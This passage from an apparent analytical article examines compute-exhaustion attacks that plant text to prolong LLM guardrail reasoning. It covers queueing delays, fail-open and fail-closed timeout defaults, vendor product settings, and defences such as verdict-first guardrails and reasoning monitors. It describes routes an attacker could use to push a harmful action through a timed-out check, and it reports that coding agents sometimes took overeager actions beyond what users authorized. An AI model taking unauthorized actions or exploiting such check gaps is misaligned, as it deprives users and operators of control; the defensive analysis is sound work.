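| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.48 | 6.89 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.69 | 2.83 |

Surprisingly, the payload had the lowest ratios on the model the researchers had optimized it for. They note that GPT-4o-mini has no separate reasoning stage, while DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model. They conclude that a model's tendency to follow instructions matters more than how deeply it reasons.

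A simpler explanation is that the models' outputs normally differ in length. In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-9B normally wrote about 30 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. If the same were true in the transfer experiment, a 2.69-fold increase on Qwen would add more text than a 39.3-fold increase on GPT-4o-mini. The transfer results include only ratios, so this can't be checked. The two models also had similar ratios in the main experiment, 23.1 and 20.6 on AgentDojo, which suggests that the ranking depends on the payload and the guardrail's instructions.

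Zhou and colleagues also argue that a more capable guardrail would not help, because models with stronger reasoning produce longer loops. This is compatible with the transfer results if "longer" refers to the total text and not to the ratio. But none of their experiments isolates capability. A test that did would compare models of different sizes from the same family, with the same instructions and generation cap, and report total tokens for each.

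The transfer results show that an attacker doesn't need access to the target model. A payload from one model lengthened the output of two others, including a commercial model the attacker could reach only through its public interface. The damage to a new target is hard to predict, because the token ratios for the same payload differ by a factor of about 15.

### Newer models and independent tests

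The eight models tested include two from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and none of the most capable commercial models of 2026. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to help produce payloads but did not test it, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 as a guardrail.

All three models appear in *Persona Guardrail* as attackers. They tried over several turns to get harmful requests past a guardrail that answers with a single token. The guardrail blocked over 85 percent of the strongest model's attacks even when the attacker had the exact list of what it permits, and it detected at least 90 percent in the other settings. These results concern wrong verdicts and don't show how much text any of the newer models would write if used as the guardrail.

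Newer models could be either more or less vulnerable. Developers have had more time to train them to treat text from web pages and tools as data, which should make them less likely to adopt a planted form. But a model that reasons longer before it answers may use more compute when an attack succeeds.

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the guardrail measurements, and the companies whose models Zhou and colleagues tested do not appear to have responded publicly. Gu and colleagues list the attack in their survey with ratios of 13 to 63 and 148, which they took from the original paper and did not remeasure. They repeat the label "tokens" for the first range, though the underlying counts are in characters. They warn in their notes against comparing the listed ratios with one another, because the ratios measure different quantities against different baselines.

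Two other papers measured similar attacks on agents rather than guardrails. *OTora*, published at the peer-reviewed conference ICML, tests agents that shop, handle email and operate a computer. The attack increased reasoning tokens up to tenfold, while the agents completed their tasks almost as accurately as before. *OverServe* (2026) describes an attack that manipulates both a tool and a prompt, so the attacker needs more access than someone who can only plant text. This attack increased resource use by an average factor of 10.3 across four models and five benchmarks of office work.

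That average is a geometric mean, the 20th root of the product of the 20 ratios, so a single extreme ratio raises it much less than it would raise an arithmetic mean. The paper also prints the normal and attacked values next to each ratio, which shows how the cap affected the results. In one case, a Qwen model went from 5 tool calls to 200, a 40-fold increase, and 200 was the most the test allowed.

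## What happens when the verdict is late or missing

A slow check delays the agent whose action is under review and can also delay other agents that share the guardrail, even if they haven't read the planted text. An operator can end the check early to protect the other agents, but the system then has to handle the action without a verdict.

### One slow check in a shared queue

Suppose that several agents send their proposed actions to one guardrail, which handles one check at a time in order of arrival. The average time a new check spends in the queue is

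W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

where λ is the average number of checks that arrive per second, S is the time one check takes, E[S²] is the average of the squared times, and ρ = λE[S] is the share of time the guardrail is busy. This is the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory. Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, apply it to a single server that writes reasoning tokens. The formula assumes that checks arrive at random and that the guardrail can keep up on average (ρ < 1).

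If 0.02 checks arrive per second, or one every 50 seconds, and each takes 5 seconds, the guardrail is busy 10 percent of the time and

W = 0.02 × 25 / (2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28 seconds

Now suppose that one check in 100 takes 730 seconds, about as long as the slowest check in the LangGraph experiment. The average check then takes 12.25 seconds, the guardrail is busy 24.5 percent of the time, and E[S²] rises from 25 to about 5,354:

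W = 0.02 × 5,354 / (2 × 0.755) ≈ 71 seconds

The guardrail is still idle three quarters of the time, yet the average wait is about 250 times longer. The formula squares the duration of each check, so the rare long checks account for more than 99 percent of the mean squared duration, E[S²]. An operator who monitors only how busy the guardrail is could easily miss the longer waits.

Few checks wait close to 71 seconds. Long checks occupy the guardrail 14.6 percent of the time, so about one new check in seven arrives during a long one and waits about six more minutes for it to end. About 15 checks queue behind each long one, and most other checks hardly wait.

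The wait grows quickly as the share of long checks rises:

| Share of checks that take 730 seconds | Time the guardrail is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.28 seconds |
| 1% | 24.5% | 71 seconds |
| 3% | 53.5% | 5.7 minutes |
| 5% | 82.5% | 25 minutes |
| 6.2% or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

*A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length* (Yang, Jiao and Xu, 2024) uses the same formula to study limits on output length. It finds that a limit affecting only a very small fraction of requests can greatly reduce the average wait. In the example above, ending every check after 30 seconds would cut the average wait from 71 seconds to 0.38 seconds. But this works only if the server stops computing at the limit. If the agent gives up after 30 seconds but the guardrail keeps generating text, the queue is as long as before.

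Most LLM servers process several requests together, in a batch. Yang and colleagues explain that in the simplest form of batching, every reply waits for the longest one in its batch. If one check in 100 is very long, about 15 percent of batches of 16 will contain at least one. Servers that return each reply as soon as it is complete avoid this problem, because a long check takes up only one place in the batch. The single-server formula therefore suits a small private guardrail better than a large commercial service.

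### Four workers and one guardrail

Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in one of their LangGraph setups, where a supervisor gives tasks to four worker agents. The workers share a guardrail that handles one check at a time. When one worker's content contained a payload, the system's throughput fell by 23.3 percent and the harmless workers waited 113 to 146 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for a normal check in this experiment.

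The formula doesn't apply exactly to such a small group. If each worker waits for its own verdict before sending another message, no more than three checks can be in the queue, so the wait can't grow without limit.

The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The researchers attribute the delays to a worker that used more than 12 minutes of guardrail time. If that was a single check, another check arriving at a random moment during it would wait about six minutes on average, roughly three times as long as the harmless workers did. Perhaps the 12 minutes covered several checks, or the harmless workers were busy with their own tasks for most of that time.

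Throughput fell by 23.3 percent, which means the same work takes about 30 percent longer. If a 12-minute delay caused all of the increase, the work would normally take about 40 minutes. If a delay of 113 to 146 seconds caused it, the normal time would be six to eight minutes. Six to eight minutes seems more likely for a short multi-agent task, but the paper doesn't explain how it calculated throughput.

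In the other two arrangements, a slow check delays the work that depends on it. One is a pipeline of four agents with a check between each stage and the next, so the delays add up. In the other, an agent passes a document to three specialists at once, each with its own guardrail call. If the task needs all three results, it has to wait for the slowest check. If each check independently has a 10 percent chance of running very long, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent. The real chance could be higher or lower, because all three specialists receive text from the same document and their checks may not be independent.

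### When a check ends without a verdict

A generation cap or timeout can protect the other agents in the queue, but the system must still either allow the unchecked action (fail-open) or block it (fail-closed). Neither choice reduces the time the other agents have already waited.

In some systems, the default follows from how the software reads the guardrail's output, and nobody chose it deliberately. According to Zhou and colleagues, when a generation cap cuts ShieldAgent off before its answer, the software doesn't find the label it expects in front of the answer and records the action as unsafe, so the system fails closed.

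By contrast, the Llama Guard wrapper in Mozilla.ai's documentation accepts any output that doesn't contain the word "unsafe", so an empty or unfinished output would pass. This should rarely matter with Llama Guard because it writes so little, but the same rule would be dangerous with a guardrail that writes its analysis before its verdict.

### Two defaults in an online shop

The most direct test of the two defaults used the ten shopping tasks in BrowserGym. Zhou and colleagues ran the attack with a 30-second timeout, once allowing the action by default and once blocking it.

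| Condition | Tasks completed | Time per step | Tokens per task | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.28 s | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no timeout | 4 of 10 | 35.28 s | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.30 s | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.51 s | 5,644 | 34 |

The success rates are weak evidence because the sample is small. Even if the two defaults were equally good for completing tasks, a gap as large as 6 to 3 would arise by chance about 37 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, treating the runs as independent).

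With blocking as the default for late or missing verdicts, the system blocked 34 of 55 actions (62 percent), although the user had asked for all of these tasks. There were also 34 timeouts, which suggests that timeouts account for all the blocking.

The guardrail timed out twice as many times with the block default as with the allow default, probably because an agent whose action fails stays on the page with the payload and tries again, which starts another slow check. Retries might also explain why the average step took 57.51 seconds despite a 30-second timeout, if the researchers counted two attempts as one step. Blocking may therefore increase the load on the guardrail as well as delay the user.

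The token counts are probably too low, so the large savings in computation from timeouts are probably overstated. In the checkout task without a timeout, the guardrail wrote about 128 tokens per second. At that speed, 17 checks that each ran for 30 seconds would produce about 65,000 tokens, or 6,500 per task, well above the 2,409 in the table. The count probably leaves out the checks that timed out. Software that abandons a call doesn't normally receive a count of the tokens the model wrote, even if the provider completes the call and charges for it.

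With the allow default, the agent completed the checkout task in 11 steps, and the guardrail timed out on 10 of them. The agent entered payment details and placed the order without a completed review. This shows that an important action can go ahead unchecked. But the purchase was harmless and the user had requested it, so a working guardrail should have allowed it.

There is less evidence that a harmful action can get through this way. Zhou and colleagues call this escalation "plausible" in one place and elsewhere report that it happened in their LangGraph experiment, but they give no table or count.

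### What products do by default

Existing products differ in their defaults, and their documentation doesn't always make clear whether a late answer counts as an error.

If a guardrail fails to execute, OpenAI's open-source Guardrails library continues by default and reports that the guardrail has not detected a violation, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. An application that reads only this result can't distinguish a harmless request from an unchecked one. Developers can turn on a strict mode that raises an error instead. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe", even though it lets unchecked content through, and calls the strict mode "fail-secure".

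The page gives an invalid model name as its example of an execution error and doesn't mention timeouts. A timed-out request usually raises an error in the software that sent it, so the library probably continues after a timeout too. But when an output reaches the generation cap before giving a verdict, the request has succeeded, and whether the missing verdict counts as an error depends on the code that reads the output.

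MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting applications, has the opposite default and explicitly applies it to timeouts. Under its *Azure Content Safety Policy*, a gateway sends requests and replies to Microsoft's moderation service. If the service returns an error or takes longer than 5 seconds, the gateway rejects the traffic. Operators can set the timeout from 1 to 30 seconds or switch to fail-open. In both modes, the gateway adds a note that the service was unavailable, so a monitoring system can count the unchecked requests.

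API7.ai's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a similar gateway, AISIX, which lets the operator choose whether it fails open. The example configuration blocks a request if the check fails or takes more than 3 seconds. The guide recommends this setting when strict enforcement matters more than availability.

Two large cloud providers describe fail-open behaviour. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips its Model Armor check and continues if the service is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. The page doesn't specify how long the platform waits before treating the service as unreachable. When the platform is set to block violations, it still reports configuration errors such as a missing permission or an exhausted quota.

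According to an October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* page, if the Azure OpenAI filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message to that effect. An application could use this message to withhold the reply, but the developer has to write the code for that.

Microsoft's filters are classifiers, so planted text can't make them write at length. But their documentation shows that commercial systems do fail open when a safety check is late. A developer who uses a reasoning guardrail with a similar setting would also expose the system to attackers who deliberately prolong the check.

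The closest commercial equivalents of the guardrails in the attack are models that review coding agents' actions. OpenAI's Codex, for example, can send actions that need approval to a reviewing agent. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's guide, shows a timed-out review leading to a denial. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex reports timeouts separately from explicit denials and notifies the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Both can be true because the system can block an action and still report that the reason was a timeout.

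Codex also ends the current turn after repeated denials, so that the agent doesn't keep asking for approval. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. If that includes timeouts, an agent could go through one slow check after another without Codex ending the turn.

Anthropic's Claude Code also withholds approval when its classifier gives no usable decision. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, Claude Code tells the agent to try again shortly if the classifier is overloaded, and blocks the action if the classifier's answer is unreadable. If the conversation is too long for the classifier, Claude Code asks the user or, when no user is present, ends the run.

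Automatic retries can multiply the delay. Claude Code retries a model request up to ten times after temporary failures, including timeouts, and each attempt has a default limit of ten minutes. If a guardrail used the same settings and every attempt ran to the limit, the action would wait almost two hours. Retrying makes sense after an ordinary outage, because the service may have recovered, but a compute-exhaustion payload is still in the input when the request is retried and can cause the same delay again.

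### Missing results without an attacker

No one appears to have publicly reported a guardrail outage caused by planted text. Anthropic's instructions for handling an overloaded classifier suggest that guardrails become unavailable in normal use, but they don't describe a specific incident.

An automated code reviewer provides a better-documented example of a model that reached its token limit before it answered. dotCMS, which makes a content management system, reported in a software update that about 43 percent of its reviews by GPT-5.5 had been failing. The developers had set a single limit of 2,048 tokens for the model's reasoning and answer, and the model sometimes used them all on reasoning and returned no text.

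The reviewer's result is advisory and developers can merge their code without it, so it isn't a guardrail. But it failed in the same way as a guardrail that reasons first and hits its generation cap before giving a verdict. The reviewer's limit was too low for the work, even without an attack.

dotCMS raised the limit to 8,000 tokens and added one retry with a larger budget and lighter reasoning. This is a sensible response to an accidental failure. For a guardrail under attack, it would almost quadruple the tokens that one attempt could use and then allow another attempt. An operator therefore needs to know why verdicts are missing before raising the limit.

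### Does every timeout policy lose?

When a verdict is late or missing, the operator can default to letting the action through unreviewed or to blocking it, which denies service. Zhou and colleagues argue that the attacker wins either way. Both defaults do harm the operator, but one can do much more harm than the other, and a simple calculation shows when each is better.

Let q be the chance that an action is harmful, given that its check has timed out. Let L be the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and D the cost of blocking a harmless one. The expected costs per timeout are

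fail-open: qL

fail-closed: (1 − q)D

Failing open costs less only if

q < D / (L + D)

Suppose a fraudulent payment costs $1,000 and blocking a legitimate purchase costs $10 in lost time. Failing open is then cheaper only if the probability of fraud is below 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. If the action is a search that could do at most $1 of damage, and blocking it still costs $10, the threshold is 91 percent, so failing open is almost always cheaper.

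OpenAI's illustrative example of internal Codex use gives a rough idea of how often a reviewer objects when there is no attack. The reviewer checked 720 of 10,000 actions and denied 7, just under 1 percent of those it checked. This rate is only a loose guide to q, because a denied action isn't necessarily harmful and a reviewer can miss harmful ones. If q is 1 percent, failing open has the lower expected loss when the possible loss from a harmful action is less than 99 times the loss from a block.

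An attacker can make that estimate badly wrong by choosing which checks time out. If q₀ is the share of all actions that are harmful, and a and b are the chances that the check of a harmful and a harmless action times out, then

q = q₀a / (q₀a + (1 − q₀)b)

When timeouts happen at random, a and b are equal and q equals q₀. But suppose an attacker has tricked an agent into proposing a fraudulent payment and planted a payload to delay the check. If a is 90 percent and b and q₀ are both 1 percent, q rises to about 48 percent. Failing open would then be a serious mistake in the payment example.

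This attack is harder than a pure denial of service because the agent must propose the harmful action and the guardrail must time out while checking it. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent would delay checks of harmless actions, which lowers q. Failing open would then be the better choice under the formula, but an operator can't tell from a timeout which kind of attacker caused it. A known policy of failing open also gives attackers a reason to combine a harmful action with a payload.

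Comparing the worst cases is therefore safer. Through one timed-out check, an attacker can cause a loss of at most L if the system fails open and at most D if it fails closed. When L is much larger than D, as with payments or deleted files, failing closed limits the damage but doesn't prevent the disruption. D should include losses from repeated attempts, since blocking led to twice as many timeouts in the online shop.

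An operator can also set different defaults for different actions. After a timeout, the online shop could let a search continue but hold a payment. The payload would still delay purchases, but it would no longer stop the agent from finding products. The operator has to sort the actions correctly, though, and some that look minor, such as changing a delivery address, can make a later action harmful.

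The length of the timeout also matters. Without a timeout, the average check in the shop took 35.28 seconds under attack, so a limit of one or two minutes might have let many more checks finish than the 30-second limit did. A longer limit helps less when the model loops until it reaches its generation cap, and it makes other users wait longer.

### Other responses to a missing verdict

Besides the two defaults, a system can ask a person, run a check that uses less compute, or let the agent continue with fewer privileges.

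Asking a person avoids an automatic decision but takes their time and attention. In the shop with the block default, it would have meant 34 questions over ten short tasks. People may also approve requests out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate for harmful actions may be lower. If it were also 97 percent, asking would be almost the same as failing open. The system still needs a default for when nobody is present.

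A cheaper check could be a one-pass classifier, perhaps a less accurate one, that runs only when the main guardrail times out. If it catches a share c of harmful actions and wrongly blocks a share f of harmless ones, the expected cost per timeout is

q(1 − c)L + (1 − q)fD

The table uses the earlier costs, with L at $1,000 and D at $10, and assumes the classifier catches 70 percent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 10 percent of harmless ones.

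| Response to a timeout | Expected cost if q is 1% | Expected cost if q is 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the action | $10.00 | $480 |
| Block the action | $9.90 | $5.20 |
| Use the cheaper check | $3.99 | $145 |

When q is 1 percent, the lower-compute check is the best choice because it lets most harmless actions through and stops most harmful ones. At 48 percent, it is far worse than blocking because it misses 30 percent of the harmful actions. With these numbers, it beats blocking only while q is below about 3 percent. It could also be less accurate under attack, because the same planted text might also mislead the classifier. It is therefore better suited to accidental timeouts, or to actions with a small possible loss, than to payments.

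The remaining option is to reduce what the agent can do until a verdict arrives. Claude Code already has a version of this. Tools that can't modify anything, such as file reads and searches, run without the classifier. According to Anthropic's error guide, edits inside the working directory also continue when the classifier is unavailable. The agent can keep examining code and preparing changes while only the actions that need approval wait.

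Codex achieves something similar with a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, the company requires Codex to work in a sandbox, and its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In OpenAI's illustrative example, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review, so they could have gone ahead even if the reviewer had stopped working.

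These restrictions reduce L, so the operator doesn't have to estimate q as precisely. If a sandbox cuts the possible loss from $1,000 to $50 and blocking still costs $10, the threshold for failing open rises from about 1 percent to 17 percent. The limits have to cover network access as well as files, because an agent that can read private data and contact any website could leak it without changing any files.

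Reduced privileges help least when the task requires an outside effect. An agent with few privileges can search for a product and fill a shopping cart, but it can't pay for the order. The system can save the cart and hold the payment until a later check or a person approves it, which preserves most of the agent's work. But if the purchase has a deadline, the attacker may still make the user miss it.

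## Which designs limit the cost of a check

A fallback policy limits the harm once a verdict is late or missing. An operator can also choose a guardrail design that keeps planted text from prolonging the check. Zhou and colleagues considered three defences and found none sufficient. Other designs put the verdict first, keep untrusted text away from the guardrail, interrupt a runaway analysis or separate the queues of different agents. Nobody appears to have published a test of these other designs against the guardrail attack, so the case for them depends on how they work and on tests with other attacks.

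### Filters, caps and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues tested only one filter, the small prompt-injection classifier that scored their payloads below 0.001. They argue that perplexity filters, which flag text that is unpredictable to a language model, would also fail because the payloads are fluent. They did not measure this, but tests of other attacks support it. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared defences for general LLM servers. A perplexity filter detected GCG-DoS, which uses computed strings, but missed the AutoDoS attack on every model.

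A filter trained on payloads of this kind might do better, but it would have to distinguish them from genuine security policies and checklists, which have a similar structure. If one document in 10,000 contained a payload, and the filter caught 90 percent of payloads and flagged 1 percent of harmless documents, about 99 percent of its alarms would be false. False alarms do less damage if the system keeps the flagged document and sends the agent's next action to a guardrail that answers with a single token.

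A generation cap limits output, but a high cap gives little protection. In the LangGraph experiment, the longest analyses reached a cap of about 82,000 tokens, roughly 116 times the normal length. A normal analysis was therefore about 700 tokens, and a cap of 2,000 would have kept the increase below threefold. If the slowest check, which took 730.8 seconds, also reached the cap, the server generated about 112 tokens per second and would have taken about 18 seconds to generate 2,000. For ShieldAgent, a cap of 512 tokens per check would have limited output to about three times normal.

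A low cap also cuts off some legitimate checks. In the simple stopping model with an average length of 170 tokens, about 5 percent of harmless checks would run past 512 tokens. With a cap at that length and three checks per action, about 14 percent of actions would lose at least one verdict. Real lengths probably vary less than this model assumes, but an operator should base the cap on the longest analyses in normal use, because the average is a poor guide to their length.

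Zhou and colleagues reject the cap as a full solution because it can leave the decision to the fallback policy. They also count the harmless workers' waits in the LangGraph experiment as a drawback of cutting checks off, but a tight cap would have shortened those waits.

Software could also reserve a few tokens under the cap for a verdict. When the analysis had used the rest, the software would stop it, add the words that introduce the verdict and let the model choose between "allow" and "block". That verdict might be less accurate because it would rest on an unfinished analysis shaped by the attacker's text. Nobody appears to have tested this method against the attack.

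The third defence is a more capable guardrail model. Zhou and colleagues reject it because they believe that stronger reasoning produces longer loops, a claim that their transfer results don't clearly support. They suggest training guardrails to comply less with planted structures, but didn't try it. The training would have to teach the model to tell where a structure came from, because a model that learned to ignore all structures might also ignore the operator's own.

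### Guardrails that give the verdict first

A guardrail that writes its label first, as Llama Guard and *Protect* do, still has a verdict if a cap or timeout cuts off the rest of its output. But this order helps only if the software reads the label as soon as it arrives and then stops the explanation or limits its length. A program that waits for the complete response is no faster than if the label came last. If the program reads the label early but doesn't limit the explanation, the agent can proceed, but the guardrail stays busy and delays other agents.

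A model with a separate reasoning stage may reason at length before its visible answer, so asking it to put the label first doesn't ensure that the label comes early. dotCMS's code reviewer failed this way when GPT-5.5 used its whole token limit on reasoning. The operator would have to turn the reasoning stage off or give it its own limit.

A model that gives its verdict immediately can't work through a difficult case in writing. *Persona Guardrail* describes the single-token guardrail that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents, and gives some idea of how accurate such a model can be. Uber's engineers compared five models running on Uber's own servers, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently answer within 100 milliseconds over the network. The figures are the rates at which each model approved requests.

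| Model | Harmless requests approved | Requests outside the agent's role approved | Adversarial requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (in use) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |

Uber chose the model that blocked the fewest harmless requests, although that model also let through the most adversarial ones. The model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which explains why it is faster than some smaller models. Its median latency is 95 milliseconds, which leaves little room to meet the target of 100 milliseconds for 90 percent of calls.

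Much of the guardrail's accuracy comes from its instructions. With only a general description of the agent, it classified 85.7 percent of messages in Uber's benchmark correctly. With a list of the tasks the agent may perform, refined once after the engineers studied the errors, it reached 95.9 percent. The share of unacceptable messages it approved fell from 25.0 to 4.7 percent, while the share of harmless messages it blocked stayed at about 3.7 percent. With only a list of forbidden requests, accuracy was 71.2 percent, mainly because the guardrail approved reasonable requests unrelated to the agent's job.

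The guardrail checks the user's request and the agent's final reply. The engineers excluded indirect prompt injection and intermediate actions from their evaluation, so the results don't show how the guardrail would judge an agent's actions, or how it would compare with one that reasons. The engineers report no compute-exhaustion test, but because the guardrail outputs a single token, a payload could only lengthen the time it takes to process the input.

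### Two stages in Claude Code's auto mode

A system can use a single-token check for most actions and reserve written reasoning for the few that look dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system in detail.

Fixed rules settle many actions, such as searches and edits inside the project, before any model runs, so planted text can't prolong a classifier check on them. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools, new subagents (helper agents that take over part of a task) and file operations outside the project. According to Anthropic's current documentation, users can also write rules that block an action or ask for approval before it reaches the classifier.

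The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its account. In the first stage, the model outputs a single token and has instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model processes the input again with instructions to reason carefully, and the second answer determines whether the action is blocked. The server can reuse most of its computation on the input, so the main additional computation is generating the written reasoning.

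Anthropic measured the effect of the second stage on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of the 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked about 850, while the full classifier blocked about 40. But reasoning also reversed some correct blocks. The full classifier missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

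The table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the first stage also has instructions to block when in doubt. A single-token check with more neutral instructions might block fewer harmless actions and miss more dangerous ones.

For compute exhaustion, the two-stage design lowers the average cost of a check but not the maximum. If the first stage takes time F, the second takes time R and the first flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions, then

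average time = F + 0.085 × R

longest time = F + (longest possible R)

If F is 0.1 seconds and R is 10 seconds, the average is 0.95 seconds. But a payload that made the second stage take 270 seconds would still delay any flagged action by that long. Because the first stage leans towards blocking, an attacker might have little trouble triggering a flag. The second stage therefore needs its own cap.

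The two stages do provide a fallback. If the second stage reaches its cap without a verdict, the system can keep the first stage's "block". A system that fails closed after a single long analysis blocks every action whose check runs out of time, whereas a two-stage system blocks only those that the first stage flagged. The first stage would flag about 8.5 percent of harmless actions if the planted text didn't influence it.

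The next table compares the longest check under several designs, assuming 20 milliseconds per output token and ignoring the time to read the input.

| Design | Longest output | Longest wait for the verdict | Verdict if the cap ends the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis first, cap of 4,096 | 4,096 tokens | 82 seconds | None |
| Analysis first, cap of 512 | 512 tokens | 10 seconds | None |
| Analysis first, forced verdict after 512 | 513 tokens | 10 seconds | Based on an unfinished analysis |
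| Label first, total cap of 512 | 512 tokens | 0.02 seconds | The label |
| Single token, then analysis with a cap of 512 | 513 tokens | 10 seconds | The first stage's "block" |
| Single token only | 1 token | 0.02 seconds | The token itself |

Anthropic published further tests in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. The classifier blocked 89 percent of 1,053 dangerous commands, while paid testers who saw the same commands in approval prompts rejected 13.6 percent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment.

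In a third evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average, so this result is weak evidence of what the classifier adds. All of these tests measure the classifier's verdicts, and Anthropic reports no test of how long the classifier can take when someone tries to prolong its reasoning.

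### Keeping untrusted text away from the guardrail

The auto mode feature most relevant to this attack is a limit on the classifier's input. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or any tool outputs, which include the contents of web pages and files. Anthropic made this choice to prevent prompt injection and to keep persuasive messages from the agent from causing bad decisions. It also removes the direct route for a compute-exhaustion payload, such as a checklist on a web page, because the classifier never receives the page's contents.

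Anthropic's account contradicts Zhou and colleagues, who write that auto mode has the same integrated design as OpenHands. They cite the 2025 announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older than the model behind the classifier. The classifier doesn't receive the files that the agent reads, so the 25.9-fold average increase in OpenHands is not an estimate for auto mode.

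Withholding text can deprive the classifier of evidence it needs. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number in a query or made it up. In the earlier invoice example, a guardrail that didn't see the invoice would have the same problem with the account number. An operator could reduce the problem by passing on a few short values, such as the account number and the amount, after checking their format with ordinary software. A field that accepts only digits can't contain a planted form.

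A guardrail can read less without becoming less accurate. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs back, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. At least in these cases, it was therefore worth keeping the user's messages but not the untrusted text. A guardrail that looks for harmful content in web pages would still have to read them.

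### What remains exposed

Even when tool outputs are removed from the classifier's input, the agent can copy text from them into a shell command or a message to an external service. That text then becomes part of a tool call, which the classifier does read. Anthropic wants the classifier to read such material because a harmless-looking command could otherwise hide a dangerous script. In Zhou and colleagues' multi-agent experiment, some payloads still worked after an agent had rewritten them, which suggests that copying by an agent doesn't reliably disable them. But this route is harder for an attacker than putting the text on a page that the guardrail reads directly, because the attacker doesn't control the agent's wording.

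A similar route exists when one agent hands work to another. When Claude Code starts a subagent, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so text that the main agent copied from a web page could reach the subagent's classifier as if it were a request from the user. Anthropic runs the classifier on the instructions before the subagent starts, mainly to catch tasks the user never asked for. This check can block a bad instruction, but it still uses compute to process it.

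The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, the file in which a project's developers give Claude standing instructions. But Anthropic doesn't let it take its rules from the project's settings files, because a downloaded repository could then supply its own exceptions. A team that accepts outside contributions should review changes to CLAUDE.md as carefully as changes to code.

The main agent still reads the text removed from the classifier's input, so an attack such as OverThink could prolong the agent's own reasoning. A second safety component, which Anthropic calls a prompt-injection probe, also scans every tool output before the agent receives it. If the probe finds a likely injection, it passes the text to the agent with a warning.

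Anthropic doesn't describe the probe's output or what happens if the probe is slow. If the probe is a one-pass classifier, its compute use depends only on the length of the text. If it writes an analysis, it could be open to compute-exhaustion attacks. The probe looks for attempts to hijack the agent's behaviour, so it may miss a payload designed only to cause delay.

Auto mode also limits repeated blocks. After three consecutive denials, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands control to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Wrongful denials alone should rarely trigger this. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, 20 of them would take about 5,000 checks on average, although several in a row are more likely if the agent keeps trying similar actions.

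This limit saves computation, but an attacker who can cause three denials in a row can use it to end an unattended run. As with Codex, it is unclear whether checks that produce no verdict count towards the limit. According to the documentation, Claude Code leaves them out of its list of recent denials.

### Monitors that interrupt the analysis

If a guardrail must read untrusted text and reason about it, the operator can have a second model monitor the reasoning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe such a monitor for general reasoning models in *Beyond Content Safety*. Four of them also wrote the paper on the guardrail attack.

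The monitor divides the reasoning into steps at each blank line. For each new step, it reads the original problem and all the reasoning so far, then checks the step for nine kinds of error, including reasoning loops and drifting away from the task. It reports whether it found an error, and if it did, the software stops the reasoning model.

The researchers tested the monitor on OverThink and on Deadlock, an attack that traps a model in a loop by manipulating its internal representation of tokens. The figures are the number of reasoning tokens relative to the number used on the same questions without an attack.

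| Model | Attack | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | OverThink | 3.39 | 0.67 |
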